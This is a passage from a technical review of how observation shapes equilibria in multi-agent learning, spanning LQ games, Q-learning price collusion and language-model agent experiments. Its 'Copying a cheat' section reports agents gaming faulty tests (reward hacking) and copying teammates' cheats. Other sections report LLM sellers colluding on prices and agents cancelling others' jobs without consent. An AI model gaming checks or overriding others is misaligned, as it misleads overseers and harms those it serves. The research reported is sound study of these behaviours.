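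One side of that condition is the fifth power of the smallest variance of the starting state or the shocks in any direction, divided by the total size of the state's variation in equilibrium. The other side grows with the number of players, the length of the game, the effect of their actions and the fourth power of their costs. Hambly and colleagues interpret this as a minimum level of noise. But noise also raises the costs, so multiplying the variance of the starting state and of every shock by ten makes both sides 10,000 times larger and the condition no easier to meet. The condition is easier to meet when variation is spread evenly over all directions and players have little effect on the state. The paper's two numerical examples that meet it last only one or two steps, and no action coefficient in them exceeds 0.05. Large populations also meet it if each player's influence shrinks in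 proportion to the number of players.

Learning can succeed well outside these limits. Hambly and colleagues took one of the games in which Mazumdar and colleagues had found cycles and gave it a deadline of ten steps. Within 1,000 rounds, each player's policy, tested against opponents already playing the equilibrium, had a cost at most 0.5 per cent higher than that of its equilibrium policy. This also happened without shocks, so noise cannot have ended the cycling. The deadline, the policies that vary with time or the different gradient are more likely reasons. In another run without shocks, the players started farther from the equilibrium and diverged, until one of them took learning steps ten times as large.

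Whether players reach an equilibrium can depend on the learning method as well as the game. *Bridging Finite and Infinite-Horizon Nash Equilibria in Linear Quadratic Games* gives an example in which gradient descent finds an equilibrium, but the backward recursion from a distant deadline oscillates without converging. In the paper's experiments, the recursion always converged with one state variable, but converged less often as the number of state variables grew.

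### Learning without knowing about the others

An agent can learn the feedback equilibrium without seeing its rivals or knowing that they exist. In *Learning under Opponent Unawareness in Linear-Quadratic Stochastic Games* (Chu, Gao and Zhang, 2026), each player sees only the state and its own actions and believes that it is alone. It fits a linear model of how the state moves, computes the best rule for a lone player in that model, and follows the rule with some random variation so that it can keep learning. It then refits the model to the latest data.

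Suppose both backlog agents start with the lone agent's coefficient of 1. Each sees a backlog that seems to drain by itself at rate 1, so each cuts its own coefficient to 0.414. In the next round the backlog seems to drain more slowly, so each raises its coefficient to 0.668. The next two values are 0.535 and 0.599, and the coefficients converge to 0.577. Each agent is wrong about why the backlog drains, but its model correctly predicts what will happen if it leaves more work, because its partner's effort depends only on the backlog.

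Chu and colleagues prove convergence if each round of best replies reduces the players' distance from the equilibrium by at least a fixed proportion. Near the equilibrium of the backlog game, each round halves that distance. The condition excludes games with several equilibria, and when it failed in their simulations, the players could oscillate indefinitely. *Certified Nash Equilibrium Learning for Nonzero-Sum Jump-Diffusion Games* (2026) makes a similar assumption for games with sudden jumps in the state, and proves convergence only when the players start with policies near the equilibrium.

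Chu and colleagues also simulate two firms in the market with slow prices described earlier. The firms earn less while they learn than they would in equilibrium. They learn much faster if someone publishes the total output.

### The policy's inputs

A trained policy can depend only on the inputs that the designer gives it. If the only input is the time, the agent can learn only a schedule of actions. If the only input is the agent's own sensor, it can respond to other agents only through what the sensor detects. The designer's choice of inputs therefore determines the information structure, perhaps unintentionally. Some training methods add a critic, a second network that estimates costs and may receive every agent's observations. The agents do not use the critic when they act, so it does not change what their policies can respond to.

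In the backlog game, taking away the view of the backlog lowers each agent's equilibrium loss, and it also makes learning easier. Consider the function

$$\Phi = \int_0^T \left(x^2 + u_1^2 + u_2^2\right)dt.$$

If agent 2 follows a schedule, any change in agent 1's schedule changes $J_1$ and $\Phi$ by the same amount, because the two differ only by agent 2's effort, which stays fixed. The same is true for agent 2. Both agents are therefore descending the same function, which has a single minimum at the open-loop equilibrium. This holds even if the backlog grows quickly by itself. If agent 2 watches the backlog, the argument fails, because agent 1's choices also change $u_2$ and therefore agent 2's effort, which $\Phi$ includes and $J_1$ does not.

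A function like $\Phi$ is called a potential. Plank and Zhang (2026), in *Learning Distributed Equilibria in Linear-Quadratic Stochastic Differential Games*, use one for groups in which each player controls its own state and uses a policy that depends only on that state. If any two players matter to each other equally, as when each cares equally about staying close to the other, independent gradient learning converges to an equilibrium from any start. The computation grows in proportion to the number of players. If some pairs matter to each other unequally, the players end up near an equilibrium, with an error at most proportional to the total mismatch. *On Linear Quadratic Potential Games* (2023) had warned that gradient learning in a related class of games could stop at a point that is not an equilibrium. Plank and Zhang avoid this by having each policy respond to the difference between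 the player's state and that state's expected value.

Their result is an equilibrium only among policies with these inputs. A player who could also see the others' states might do better by responding to shocks to those states.

More inputs can also leave it unclear which equilibrium the agents will learn. If an agent sees both the clock and the backlog, every training run starts from the same backlog, and nothing random happens, the agents can learn any of a family of equilibria, as the section on noise explained. Their initial policies determine which one. Random starts or shocks remove the ambiguity, but only if they continue while the agents learn.

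### Pricing agents that remember one period

The best-known simulation of learned behaviour in markets is by Emilio Calvano, Giacomo Calzolari, Vincenzo Denicolò and Sergio Pastorello, who published it in 2020. Two firms repeatedly choose one of 15 prices at the same time. Each uses Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimates $Q(s,a)$ of the total discounted profit from choosing price $a$ in situation $s$. After earning profit $\pi$ and reaching situation $s'$, the firm updates one entry:

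$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[\pi + \delta \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right].$$

Each situation is a pair of prices from the previous period, so there are 225 situations. The learning rate $\alpha$ is 0.15 and the discount factor $\delta$ is 0.95. The firms usually choose the price with the highest estimate but sometimes try one at random, which they do less often over time.

In a single period, the Nash price is 1.473 and the price that maximises joint profit is 1.925. Calvano and colleagues found that the firms ended up with about 85 per cent of the extra profit that perfect collusion would bring. When they forced one firm to undercut for one period, the rival cut its price too, and both prices then returned to the earlier level. They called this a reward-punishment scheme.

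Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated the experiment with 1,024 pairs. They measured collusion by price, on a scale from 0 at the Nash price to 1 at the joint-profit price, and found an average of 0.67. The demand formula gives a profit gain of about 86 per cent at that price, which agrees with the earlier result of 85 per cent. After a forced undercut, the rival's price fell in 1,013 pairs and both prices returned in 1,006. The undercut was unprofitable in 92 per cent of pairs.

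Calvano and colleagues published a version with imperfect monitoring in 2021, based on Green and Porter's model of cartels. Given enough time, the agents again learned to collude. Low prices, whether caused by a rival or by weak demand, set off temporary price wars.

### Threats or unfinished learning

If these agents had learned a working threat, neither could gain by changing its strategy. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso tested this by stopping the learning, fixing one agent's strategy and calculating the best reply to it. Switching to that reply raised the other agent's discounted profit by 17.5 per cent on average. The strategies that produced the high prices formed a Nash equilibrium, with each a best reply to the other, in only one of the 1,024 pairs.

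Calvano and colleagues had reported that about half of their sessions ended in an equilibrium along the path of play. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think the results differ because the two papers check different deviations. They read the earlier test as checking whether an agent could gain by changing one price and then returning to its learned strategy. Passing this test guarantees a best reply only if the agent passes it in every situation, including those that its own strategy never reaches. An agent gains most by leaving the usual path and continuing to deviate. Longer training reduces this gain but does not remove it. The gain was still 10.4 per cent in five pairs trained until their strategies stopped changing.

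Two of the paper's other tests give less support than it suggests to the idea that nothing is being enforced. The rival also cuts its price after a forced price increase, and in 914 pairs the prices return to the same pattern from every possible situation. Both would also happen if the two firms charged a low price for one period after any surprise and then went back to the high one, which can be a real threat.

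The remaining tests suggest that each agent has adapted to one particular partner. When agents from different training runs met with learning switched off, the price measure fell from 0.67 to 0.13. Against a scripted firm that cooperates until someone undercuts it and then charges the Nash price forever, 77 per cent of the agents undercut within four periods. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) points out that Q-learning is too slow to learn in a live market. A firm would therefore have to train its agent beforehand, and the agent would then meet rivals it had never trained with. Calvano and colleagues found that rematched agents could partly restore their profits if they kept learning, but this took tens of thousands of periods.

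The incomplete-learning explanation is that random experiments become rare before the agents have tried most alternatives, so their estimates for unusual situations stay wrong. John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes tested a version of this explanation in 2024 with agents designed to maximize only current profit. When the agents updated their estimates for every price in each period, including prices they had not charged, prices fell to the competitive level.

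The number of possible prices also matters. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso increased it from 15 to 200 without lengthening the training, the price measure fell from 0.64 to 0.23. With 15 prices, the table has 3,375 entries, and the agents update each about 590 times on average over two million periods of training. With 200 prices, it has eight million entries, so the agents never try most of them.

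### Taking away the memory

Agents with no memory cannot punish anyone, so simulating them directly tests whether prices can exceed the Nash level without punishment. Hansen and colleagues found that they can, using bandit algorithms, which estimate the profit from each price without conditioning on past prices. Eschenbaum and colleagues let each Q-learning agent see its own last price but not its rival's. Collusion among these agents survived when they met new partners, unlike collusion among agents that saw both prices.

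An agent that does not see its rival's price cannot respond to being undercut. By the previous section's argument about undetectable deviations, prices above the one-period Nash level therefore cannot be an equilibrium among such agents. Yet prices remain high when the rival's price is removed from the inputs, so they must result from the agents' failure to discover more profitable replies. High prices alone are therefore no evidence that agents have learned threats, though agents with more memory may still learn them.

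The case for incomplete learning is strong for Q-learning with tables, but less clear for other methods. A neural network need not visit every situation because it generalises from similar ones. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) reports that agents with neural networks learned collusive strategies faster than Q-learning in some runs, and began to raise prices as soon as they could. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) reviews studies in which collusion emerges and others in which it is fragile, and shifts the focus to designers, who may choose algorithms that collude.

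### Sharing what the agents see

The pricing agents need to remember only two prices, but agents with private signals about a hidden state may need to remember their whole history, which makes learning much harder. If each signal has ten possible values, an agent has $10^{20}$ possible histories after 20 steps. It would have to learn what to do after each of them while the other agents were changing their policies.

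Sharing information reduces this number. If the agents publish their signals two steps late, only the latest two are private, which leaves 100 possibilities. The published record gives all the agents a common belief to work from, as in the common-information approach described earlier. The record keeps growing, but if the signals are informative enough about the state, the agents can soon ignore old ones. *Partially Observable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Information Sharing* (2023) uses shared information in this way. It argues that finding an equilibrium is intractable in general without such sharing, and gives a learning method whose running time grows only slightly faster than a polynomial when agents share information and their signals are informative.

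Sharing also changes the game that the agents learn, sometimes for the worse. As the section on noise showed, backlog agents that receive the same noisy readings lose slightly more in equilibrium if they also see each other's efforts.

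## Experiments with language-model agents

A language-model agent reads a text, called the prompt, and answers with a move. It can observe other agents only through the prompt or through files and messages that it opens, so an experimenter can change the information structure by deleting a line and running the same agents again. This isolates the effect of observation if the task, the payoffs and the rest of the instructions stay the same. Studying equilibrium also requires that each agent's payoff depend on the other agents' moves. Few experiments meet both conditions.

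### Seeing where the others went

The closest attempt is *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026). Sixteen agents each have one job to finish before a deadline. In every round, each agent that is still waiting picks one of two servers. Server A can process six jobs per round and server B two. If a server receives more requests than it can process, it accepts as many as it can at random and rejects the rest. In one version, all the agents see how many requests each server received and rejected in the previous round. In the other, the prompt leaves these counts out.

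The groups took longer to finish their jobs with the counts than without them. In each of the 12 groups that ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna with the counts, all 16 agents first chose A. The ten that A turned away then all moved to B, and the eight that B turned away all went back to A. Each of the ten had one chance in five of getting into B, while an agent that stayed with A as the other nine moved would have had A to itself. Without the counts, most of the rejected agents tried A again.

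Agents do worse when they can see more in both the server experiment and the backlog game. The agents in the server experiment responded to the previous round's crowding as if no other agent would respond to it, whereas each agent in the backlog game correctly expects its partner to respond.

The same counts helped when server A had recovered from a failure but the official status report, which was two rounds old, still listed it as down. With Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5, 74.0 per cent of jobs missed the deadline when the agents could not see the counts and 19.8 per cent when they could. A single successful request in the counts showed that A was working again. This line of the prompt therefore contained information about both the other agents' actions and the state of the servers, and its effect depended on which mattered more.

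Goodyear, Guo and Johari (2025), in *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior*, varied what agents saw of each other's choices in a repeated traffic game, where a route gets slower as more agents choose it. An agent's prompt listed either its own past choices or everyone's. Agents that saw only their own choices changed routes less often and stayed closer to the equilibrium. Giving agents a summary instead of the full transcript had a similar effect, as did telling them how much better they could have done instead of their raw payoff. On the simpler network, which has two routes, an agent that knows the number of drivers can work out how many took each route from its own travel time. Hiding the others' choices there makes this information harder to extract but doesn't remove it, so part of the effect may come from how much the agents have to read.

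Other experiments change too many things at once. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) used a task in which agents lose nothing by helping. It hid the other agents' earnings but also removed public notices and the agent's own private notes, and two smaller models cooperated much better. In a trading task, *CollabSim* (2026) gave agents a dashboard with information about their partners. The agents with the dashboard accepted more trades in seven of eight settings, but across the study's tasks, the extra activity improved results only where it addressed what the task required.

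### Nine jobs, eight places

Ezaki and colleagues also built a situation simple enough to have a known equilibrium. Their program played the opening rounds so that every group reached the last round in the same position, with nine jobs left and room for six at A and two at B. The status report still listed A as down. The groups differed only in whether they also saw a record of a request that had just succeeded at A. No agent could see what the others were choosing.

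If $m$ agents choose A and $b$ choose B, the servers complete

$$\min(m,6) + \min(b,2)$$

jobs, which is at most eight. When all nine agents choose A with the same probability, independently of each other, the equilibrium probability is 0.81. Either server then gives a job an 81 per cent chance, and the group completes 7.29 jobs on average. A split of seven and two is also an equilibrium and completes eight jobs, but agents with identical prompts have no way to settle which two should go to B. These are the average numbers of completed jobs over 24 groups:

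| Model | Success record hidden | Success record shown |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 5.75 | 6.00 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 6.21 | 6.00 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 6.29 | 6.04 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 2.12 | 6.00 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.88 | 4.88 |

After seeing the record, four of the five models sent nearly every request to A and left B idle, while Gemini sent too many to B. Neither pattern is an equilibrium. An agent that joins eight others at A has a two-in-three chance of a place there, but it would be certain of one at B. The agents had not been told how many jobs were left, which might have explained their choices, but telling them made little difference. Haiku still chose A every time, and Luna chose A more often with one layout of the status report and less often with another.

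A random number in the prompt, with no explanation of its purpose, helped two of the models. In one condition all nine members of a group had the same number, and in the other each had a different one. Across the whole experiment, the agents received the same set of prompts in both conditions, grouped differently. Different numbers raised the average from 5.12 to 7.25 jobs for Sol and from 5.50 to 7.25 for Gemini, although the overall share of requests to A hardly changed. The average of 7.25 is close to the equilibrium figure, but the agents did not reach it by randomising. Copies of one model tend to give the same answer to the same text, so the variation had to come from differences in their prompts.

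A second experiment by the same group changed what agents believed about other agents' information. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), 50 GPT agents chose between roads after receiving a routing tip. When the tip came with a one-sentence warning that others might follow it, the agents crowded onto one road, and the average journey rose from 64 to 95 minutes. Any agent on the crowded road could have saved 69 minutes by switching alone. The agents seem to have considered how others would react to the tip but not how they would react to the warning. People in mixed groups increasingly took the road that the agents avoided. With 15 agents and 5 people, the agents' journeys averaged 80 minutes and the people's 44.

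### Copying a cheat

The largest set of experiments on what agents see concerns cheating. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave programming problems to 20,111 agents in 17 experiments. Each problem came with tests, one of which required a wrong answer, so correct code always failed that test. Agents were told not to tailor their code to the tests and to report any problem they could not solve as specified. An agent counted as cheating if its code passed the faulty test, for example by returning the wrong answer for that one input.

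Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna, which cheated in 7 per cent of cases when it worked alone. In teams, agents could open a file with the code their teammates had submitted in the previous round, marked as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work.

In the live teams behind those figures, some problems may have tempted every agent to cheat more than other problems did, so Vaid also planted cheats in the file. A single accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44 to 96 per cent for GPT-5.6 Luna, from 9 to 86 per cent for GPT-4.1 and from 17 to 58 per cent for GPT-5.6 Terra. Luna's rate was high even without one because the instructions said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Of the 68 lone agents that read that statement, 30 cheated without having seen anyone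 else's work. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated after seeing an accepted cheat, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

In a further experiment, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours without any mark of acceptance. One planted agent cheated in every round. Three rounds after the first exposure, 30 per cent of the agents cheated when the honest agents stayed silent, and 12 per cent when some of them posted warnings. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated at a rate of 44 per cent, and the rest at 2 per cent. After the start, the agents' own play determined who had a cheating neighbour, so this gap is weaker evidence that seeing cheating causes cheating than the results from the planted records.

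None of this can be a strategic response in the sense of the earlier sections, because an agent's result did not depend on what its teammates did. In most of the experiments, the "teammate" was saved code that could not react. An agent could only learn from the file. Vaid considers two things it might have learned: that the system tolerates cheating, and how to write a cheat that works.

The marks of acceptance support the first explanation, since adding a single line about an audit that had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater cut copying from 96 to 68 per cent. But most agents still copied the cheat, and most also copied one that the file marked as rejected. When another AI agent reviewed the code and rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents that saw them cheated anyway. These results favour the second explanation, as does an experiment in which the file presented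 the same cheat either as a teammate's work or as the agent's own earlier attempt. All 84 agents copied the teammate's cheat and 72 of 84 copied their own, so having a working example mattered much more than whose it was.

Agents could also learn from failures. When they saw six honest teammates fail the test, 14 per cent cheated, although they had no cheat to copy. None of the agents with an empty file cheated. "Imitation" is therefore a little too narrow a term, because the agents used other agents' results as evidence about what would pass and what was allowed.

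These experiments isolate the effect of observation better than almost any others, but their task is not a game. They matter here mainly as a warning about interpreting results from LQ games. If agents in an LQ game work less after seeing their partner work less, they may be copying their partner rather than moving to another equilibrium, and the change in behaviour alone would not show which.

### Prices, a queue and conflicting orders

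Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports several experiments in which agents have conflicting interests. In the first, three to eight agents sold goods with identical wholesale costs, and each tried to maximise its own profit. This is Bertrand competition, in which firms choose prices, and in a single round it drives the price down to cost. When the agents had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When they could not send messages but could see everyone's prices on a public board, they still colluded, matching prices to the penny.

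The second result suggests that seeing prices is enough for collusion, but Anthropic reports no condition without the board, so we cannot tell how much the board contributed. Copies of one model might choose similar high prices without seeing each other's, just as copies of one model chose the same server. An experiment without the board would also have to delay the sales figures, because a seller whose customers disappear can guess that someone has undercut it. Anthropic also does not describe forcing a price cut, the test that researchers used to look for threats in Q-learning agents.

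Another pricing result depends on the instructions. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) found that agents in repeated bidding lowered their bids together until they reached nearly the best joint outcome. Their prompt had told them to aim for cooperation at low bids, signal this by bidding low, and match an opponent that did the same. The agents followed this advice well, but the result does not show what they would have done without it.

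In Anthropic's job-queue experiment, agents submitted jobs to a system with limited capacity and had no other means of coordinating. In one run, the system accepted 117 of their 2.4 million requests, or about one in 20,500. Each extra request may have helped the agent that sent it and slowed down everyone else, so an equilibrium with too many requests is plausible, but a bad habit shared by the agents would produce the same numbers. Comparing them with agents that could see the load on the system might have distinguished the two explanations, but the report includes no such comparison.

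Anthropic also gave three copies of a model incompatible orders to convert the same software, each into a different programming language. None knew at first that the others existed, and the agents soon assumed that somebody was obstructing them on purpose. Across 120 runs per model, 98 per cent of those with Claude Mythos 5 ended in a truce, while most of those with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 either ended with one agent forcing out the others or did not settle. Unlike open-loop players, these agents did not know who else was playing or what the others wanted. The agents were not told about each other at the start of any run, so the experiment compares models but does not measure how much the missing knowledge mattered.

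### One agent for everybody, or one each

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared three arrangements in settings where several people share a scarce resource, such as a computing budget or a clinic's calendar. In the first, a single coordinator served everyone. In the second, each person had their own agent, and the agents could send messages. The third also gave each person an agent, but the agents could not send messages. Separate agents did worse than the coordinator in every setting.

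In the terms of the earlier sections, the coordinator minimises a joint cost and the other arrangements are games, so the gap between them resembles the price of anarchy more than the price of information. The comparison between teams with and without messages is closer to what agents can learn about each other, and its result depended on the setting. When researchers' agents shared a computing budget, Claude Opus 5 teams achieved 30 per cent of the best possible result with messages and 7 per cent without them, while the coordinator achieved 64 per cent. In the clinic, teams without messages did as well as or better than teams with them for four of the five models. Opus 5 teams booked 81.0 per cent of urgent patients correctly without messages and 69.5 per cent with them.

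The likely reason is that all the agents in the clinic could see the calendar and each other's patient notes, so they observed the state even without a private channel. This is only an interpretation, because the budget and the clinic differ in many other ways.

Incentives and information also explain only part of the teams' losses. When Paliskara and colleagues told the clinic's agents not to send urgent patients elsewhere, to act on information from any caller, and to book before ending the call, the success rate of Opus 5 teams rose from 70.5 to 95.3 per cent, above the coordinator's 84.3 per cent. Of the patients these teams had failed when the facts arrived over several calls, 80 per cent had at least one agent who held all the relevant facts by the end.

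Anthropic found a similar failure in groups that shared one goal. Four agents chose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts they all knew favoured the worse option, but the private facts each agent held, taken together, favoured the better one. After discussion, groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time, and groups of other models did so between 17 and 36 per cent of the time. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. In team theory, members who can talk freely should do as well as that single agent. These groups could talk freely, so their shortfall came from agents not mentioning facts or not taking each other's facts seriously enough.

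### False reports

In *Be Careful Who You Trust* (Liu, Dalton and colleagues, 2026), agents play a Stag Hunt. An agent that chooses Stag earns 4 if enough players choose it and 0 otherwise, while one that chooses Hare always earns 2. The agents move one after another and read all earlier moves, but a program secretly reverses the moves of some agents before the others see them.

In groups of five that needed three Stags, actual success fell from 97 per cent of rounds with one reversed agent to 12 per cent with four. The agents' original choices would have succeeded in 97 and 78 per cent of rounds, respectively. Most of the fall in actual success occurred because the reversed moves also counted in the game. If all five agents choose Stag and the program reverses four of them, only one Stag remains. The design therefore changes both what the agents see and what happens to them. As the paper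 points out, isolating the effect of misleading reports would require reporting false moves while carrying out the agents' original choices.

The paper also tests whether the agents' choices make sense given what they saw. With these payoffs, Stag is worth choosing if each of the other four players is at least 39 per cent likely to choose it. Simple rules that estimate this probability from the visible moves and apply the threshold matched 83 to 85 per cent of the agents' choices. This figure slightly overstates the evidence, because agents usually chose Stag whatever the rules predicted in close cases. Six of the seven models also chose Stag more often as the estimate rose above the threshold, which is stronger evidence that they responded to what they saw.

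Anthropic tested only how agents handle unreliable signals, without a game. One agent chose routes using reports from four scripted scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. The reports overlapped, so an attentive agent could work out which scout was lying, whereas a Kalman filter assumes that the agent already knows how reliable each reading is. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 still made about 85 per cent of its decisions correctly, while the Sonnet models fell to 62 per cent.

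### Are these the players of the theory?

The equilibria in the earlier sections describe players who work out a best reply, have fixed cost functions, and know what the others can see. Language-model agents meet each of these conditions only some of the time.

The experiment with nine jobs shows that agents can fail to find a best reply that takes one line of arithmetic. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (Kang, 2026) gives a more optimistic argument that does not assume agents choose the best reply. Each agent keeps a range of hypotheses about its opponent's strategy, updates their probabilities from the moves it sees, draws one at random according to those probabilities, and plays well against it. In an endlessly repeated game, play eventually comes close to a Nash equilibrium if agents give their opponent's true strategy some probability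 from the start and the payoffs fall outside a class that includes rock-paper-scissors. The proof also covers agents that have to learn their own payoffs from noisy results.

The guarantee requires patient agents and concerns the long run, whereas the server agents had at most four rounds. It also requires every agent to see every move, a condition Kang does not vary, and it does not determine which of a repeated game's many equilibria the agents will approach. The tests used Qwen 3.5-27B, a small open model, playing against copies of itself in five games. When the model only predicted the opponent's next move and replied to it, it could reach equilibria of a single round but generally failed to sustain those that rely on future rewards. It did sustain them when it followed a procedure that made it infer the opponent's strategy and compare long-run plans, so the success depended on the procedure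 as well as the model.

Predicting a partner's actions does not always help. *Observe, Share, or Predict?* (Szlatincsán, Ziliotto and colleagues, 2026) studied two agents, a simulated person and a robot, that did household tasks together and could not send messages. The experiment separately switched on three aids: seeing what the partner was doing when both were in the same room, exchanging knowledge of where objects were, and predicting the partner's next action before choosing one's own. Over 1,000 tasks, seeing the partner reduced wasted effort for all four models, though this aid also gave the agent the partner's current view of the objects. Exchanging knowledge shortened the work by up to a quarter. Having to predict the partner's next action lowered the success rate in 15 of 16 comparisons.

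The agents were thus better at reacting to a partner than at anticipating one. This is a serious problem for the analogy with LQ games, because agents that never anticipate their partner's actions would have no reason to start differently when their partner can see the state.

A prompt can state an agent's payoffs, but the agent's behaviour also reflects the model's own preferences. In *Worse Together*, all the agents had the same kind of task, yet the GPT and Qwen models cancelled or cut back other agents' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, and Claude Opus 5 never did. In *When Numbers Start Talking*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2026) told GPT-4o agents that they were either cooperative or selfish before they played four classic two-player games. The payoffs in each game stayed the same, but in one of them, Snowdrift, the assigned personality strongly affected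 how often the agents cooperated. It made no visible difference there whether they could exchange text, only numbers or nothing. Predicting an equilibrium therefore requires knowing the cost functions that the agents act on, which may differ from those in the prompt.

The third condition is the easiest to arrange, because the experimenter can tell the agents who sees what. Most of these experiments leave this out. The exception is the routing warning, in which a sentence about how other agents might use the tip added half an hour to the average journey.

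A group's average behaviour can also match expectations when its members don't follow the expected rules. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) repeated a large Prisoner's Dilemma experiment, replacing the people with agents that always saw their neighbours' last moves. Nine models given the same payoffs and network cooperated at very different rates. With the model closest to the human average, cooperation fell and then levelled off much as it had among people, but the agents differed less from each other than people did and responded differently to their neighbours' moves. Similarly, if agents in an LQ game had the predicted total cost, that alone would be weak evidence that they were playing the predicted equilibrium.

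### A direct test

No published experiment seems to have given language-model agents the same LQ task under all four observation patterns of the two-player game and compared the results with the predicted costs, though such an experiment would not be hard to run.

Let two agents start with 100 support tickets and play 20 rounds. In each round, both say at the same time how many tickets they will clear, with fractions allowed. An agent's penalty for the round is the square of the backlog that remains plus 16 times the square of the number it cleared itself, all divided by 100. An agent that watches learns the backlog before every round. An agent that does not watch writes down all 20 numbers at the start. Both know from the outset which of them watches. The earlier equations, rewritten for rounds instead of continuous time, give these predictions, with agent 1 first in each pair:

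| Who watches | Tickets cleared in round 1 | Total penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 13.0, 13.0 | 181, 181 |
| Neither | 14.8, 14.8 | 168, 168 |
| Only agent 1 | 16.7, 10.5 | 208, 150 |
| Only agent 2 | 10.5, 16.7 | 150, 208 |

Ranked by penalty, the four patterns fall in the same order as in continuous time. Agents minimising their combined penalty would each start with 19.5 tickets and each incur a penalty of 156, regardless of who observed whom.

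The first round is the most informative part of the experiment because every agent has the same information, that there are 100 tickets, and has seen nothing to copy or react to. If an agent on a schedule starts with fewer tickets when it learns that its partner will be watching, it must be anticipating the partner's response. The theory predicts a drop from 14.8 to 10.5. From the second round on, a watching agent can work out its partner's move by subtraction and copy it.

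Total penalties are a less sensitive measure because they differ by only 8 per cent between the first two rows, and ordinary mistakes could easily hide that difference. When only one agent watches, its predicted penalty is 39 per cent higher than its partner's, so the two patterns with a single watcher offer a better chance of detecting an effect.

Pairing an agent with a scripted partner would test whether it can find a best reply when it does not have to guess the partner's strategy. The experimenter could tell some agents that the partner will clear 13.0 tickets, then 9.6, then 7.1, and so on, whatever the agent does, and tell others that the partner will always clear 13 per cent of the tickets left. If the agent clears these same numbers itself, the partner's moves are identical in both cases. But the best first move is 15.3 tickets against the fixed plan and 13.0 against the rule.

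The experimenter could add 20 tickets halfway through to find out what rule a watching agent follows. Two watching agents should each clear 2.6 more tickets in the next round than they otherwise would, and if only one agent watches, it should clear 4.4 more. The instructions could mention that tickets may occasionally appear or disappear, with equal probability. This would leave the predicted moves unchanged and rule out the extra equilibria that depend on remembering the starting backlog.

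Three checks would make the results easier to interpret. The first is to have each agent clear the backlog alone, where the best first move is 22.1 tickets. An agent that gets this badly wrong has trouble with the arithmetic, so its play against others reveals little about its strategy. The second is to pair different models as well as copies of the same one, since copies may choose alike for reasons unrelated to the game. The third is to run the task with and without a tool for writing code. A capable model with the tool may recognise the textbook problem and compute the equilibrium, which would show that it knows the theory but not how it behaves when the problem is less neatly set up.

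The same kind of test would work for three agents in a ring once someone solves the equations of Janani S K and colleagues for a particular game.

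## What agents see of each other in deployed systems

An experimenter can decide which agents observe the others, but in a deployed system, what agents see of each other usually depends on choices people made for other reasons, such as how to split up a long task, which data a software company may use, or where to mount a car's sensors.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) sorts deployments by who governs the agents: one organisation, several organisations under agreed rules, or no central authority, as on the open internet. Who governs the agents also determines who can change the information structure. A company that runs every agent can change what each one sees, but it can't do this for agents that belong to others.

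### Teams under one operator

A language-model agent plans a step, acts through its tools, and reads the result before planning again. How much it sees of other agents while it works depends on how the operator sets up the team.

*How we built our multi-agent research system* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a team of agents that see very little of each other's work. A lead agent divides a question among several subagents, each with its own context window (the text a model can take into account at once). The subagents search in parallel and return condensed findings. They cannot consult each other, and the lead agent cannot redirect them while they work. This is closest to one-sided observation at intervals, since the lead agent sees reports and the subagents see only their instructions. The team scored 90 per cent higher than a single agent on Anthropic's internal test, but Anthropic attributed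 most of the gain to the team's ability to process more text. The test did not include a team whose members could see each other's work.

In *Don't Build Multi-Agents* (2025), Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, argued that agents should see the full history of each other's work, not only messages, because every action involves unwritten decisions. In its example, two subagents build parts of a clone of the game Flappy Bird. One makes a background in the style of Super Mario, the other makes a bird that does not match, and a third agent has to combine them. The simplest way to share the full history is to use one agent.

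Both arguments concern agents that are all supposed to serve one goal, so incentives play no part in them. A team that uses information perfectly never does worse with more of it. Isolation can help only because language models use information imperfectly, and a long history takes a lot of compute to read and can distract from the task. Sharing helps most when the parts of the work have to fit together. Anthropic said that its design was poorly suited to tasks with many dependencies, so the two companies disagree less than their conclusions suggest.

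Agents that share a code repository are closer to the closed-loop structure with memory. Each can read the current code and, in the change log, every earlier version. If the agents have separate accounts, the log also shows who changed what, so they need not infer each other's actions from the state as the backlog agents did. They still cannot see each other's unfinished work or intentions unless they also have a message board and choose to post them.

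Anderson reports in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that Anthropic compared a coordinated group of agents with agents that each searched their own section of some code for security flaws. The two groups found similar numbers of flaws for the same amount of text processed. An agent can find a flaw within its own section without help, so sharing should matter little in this task. Anderson expects coordination to help more in real attacks, where an agent can use another's discovery to decide what to look for.

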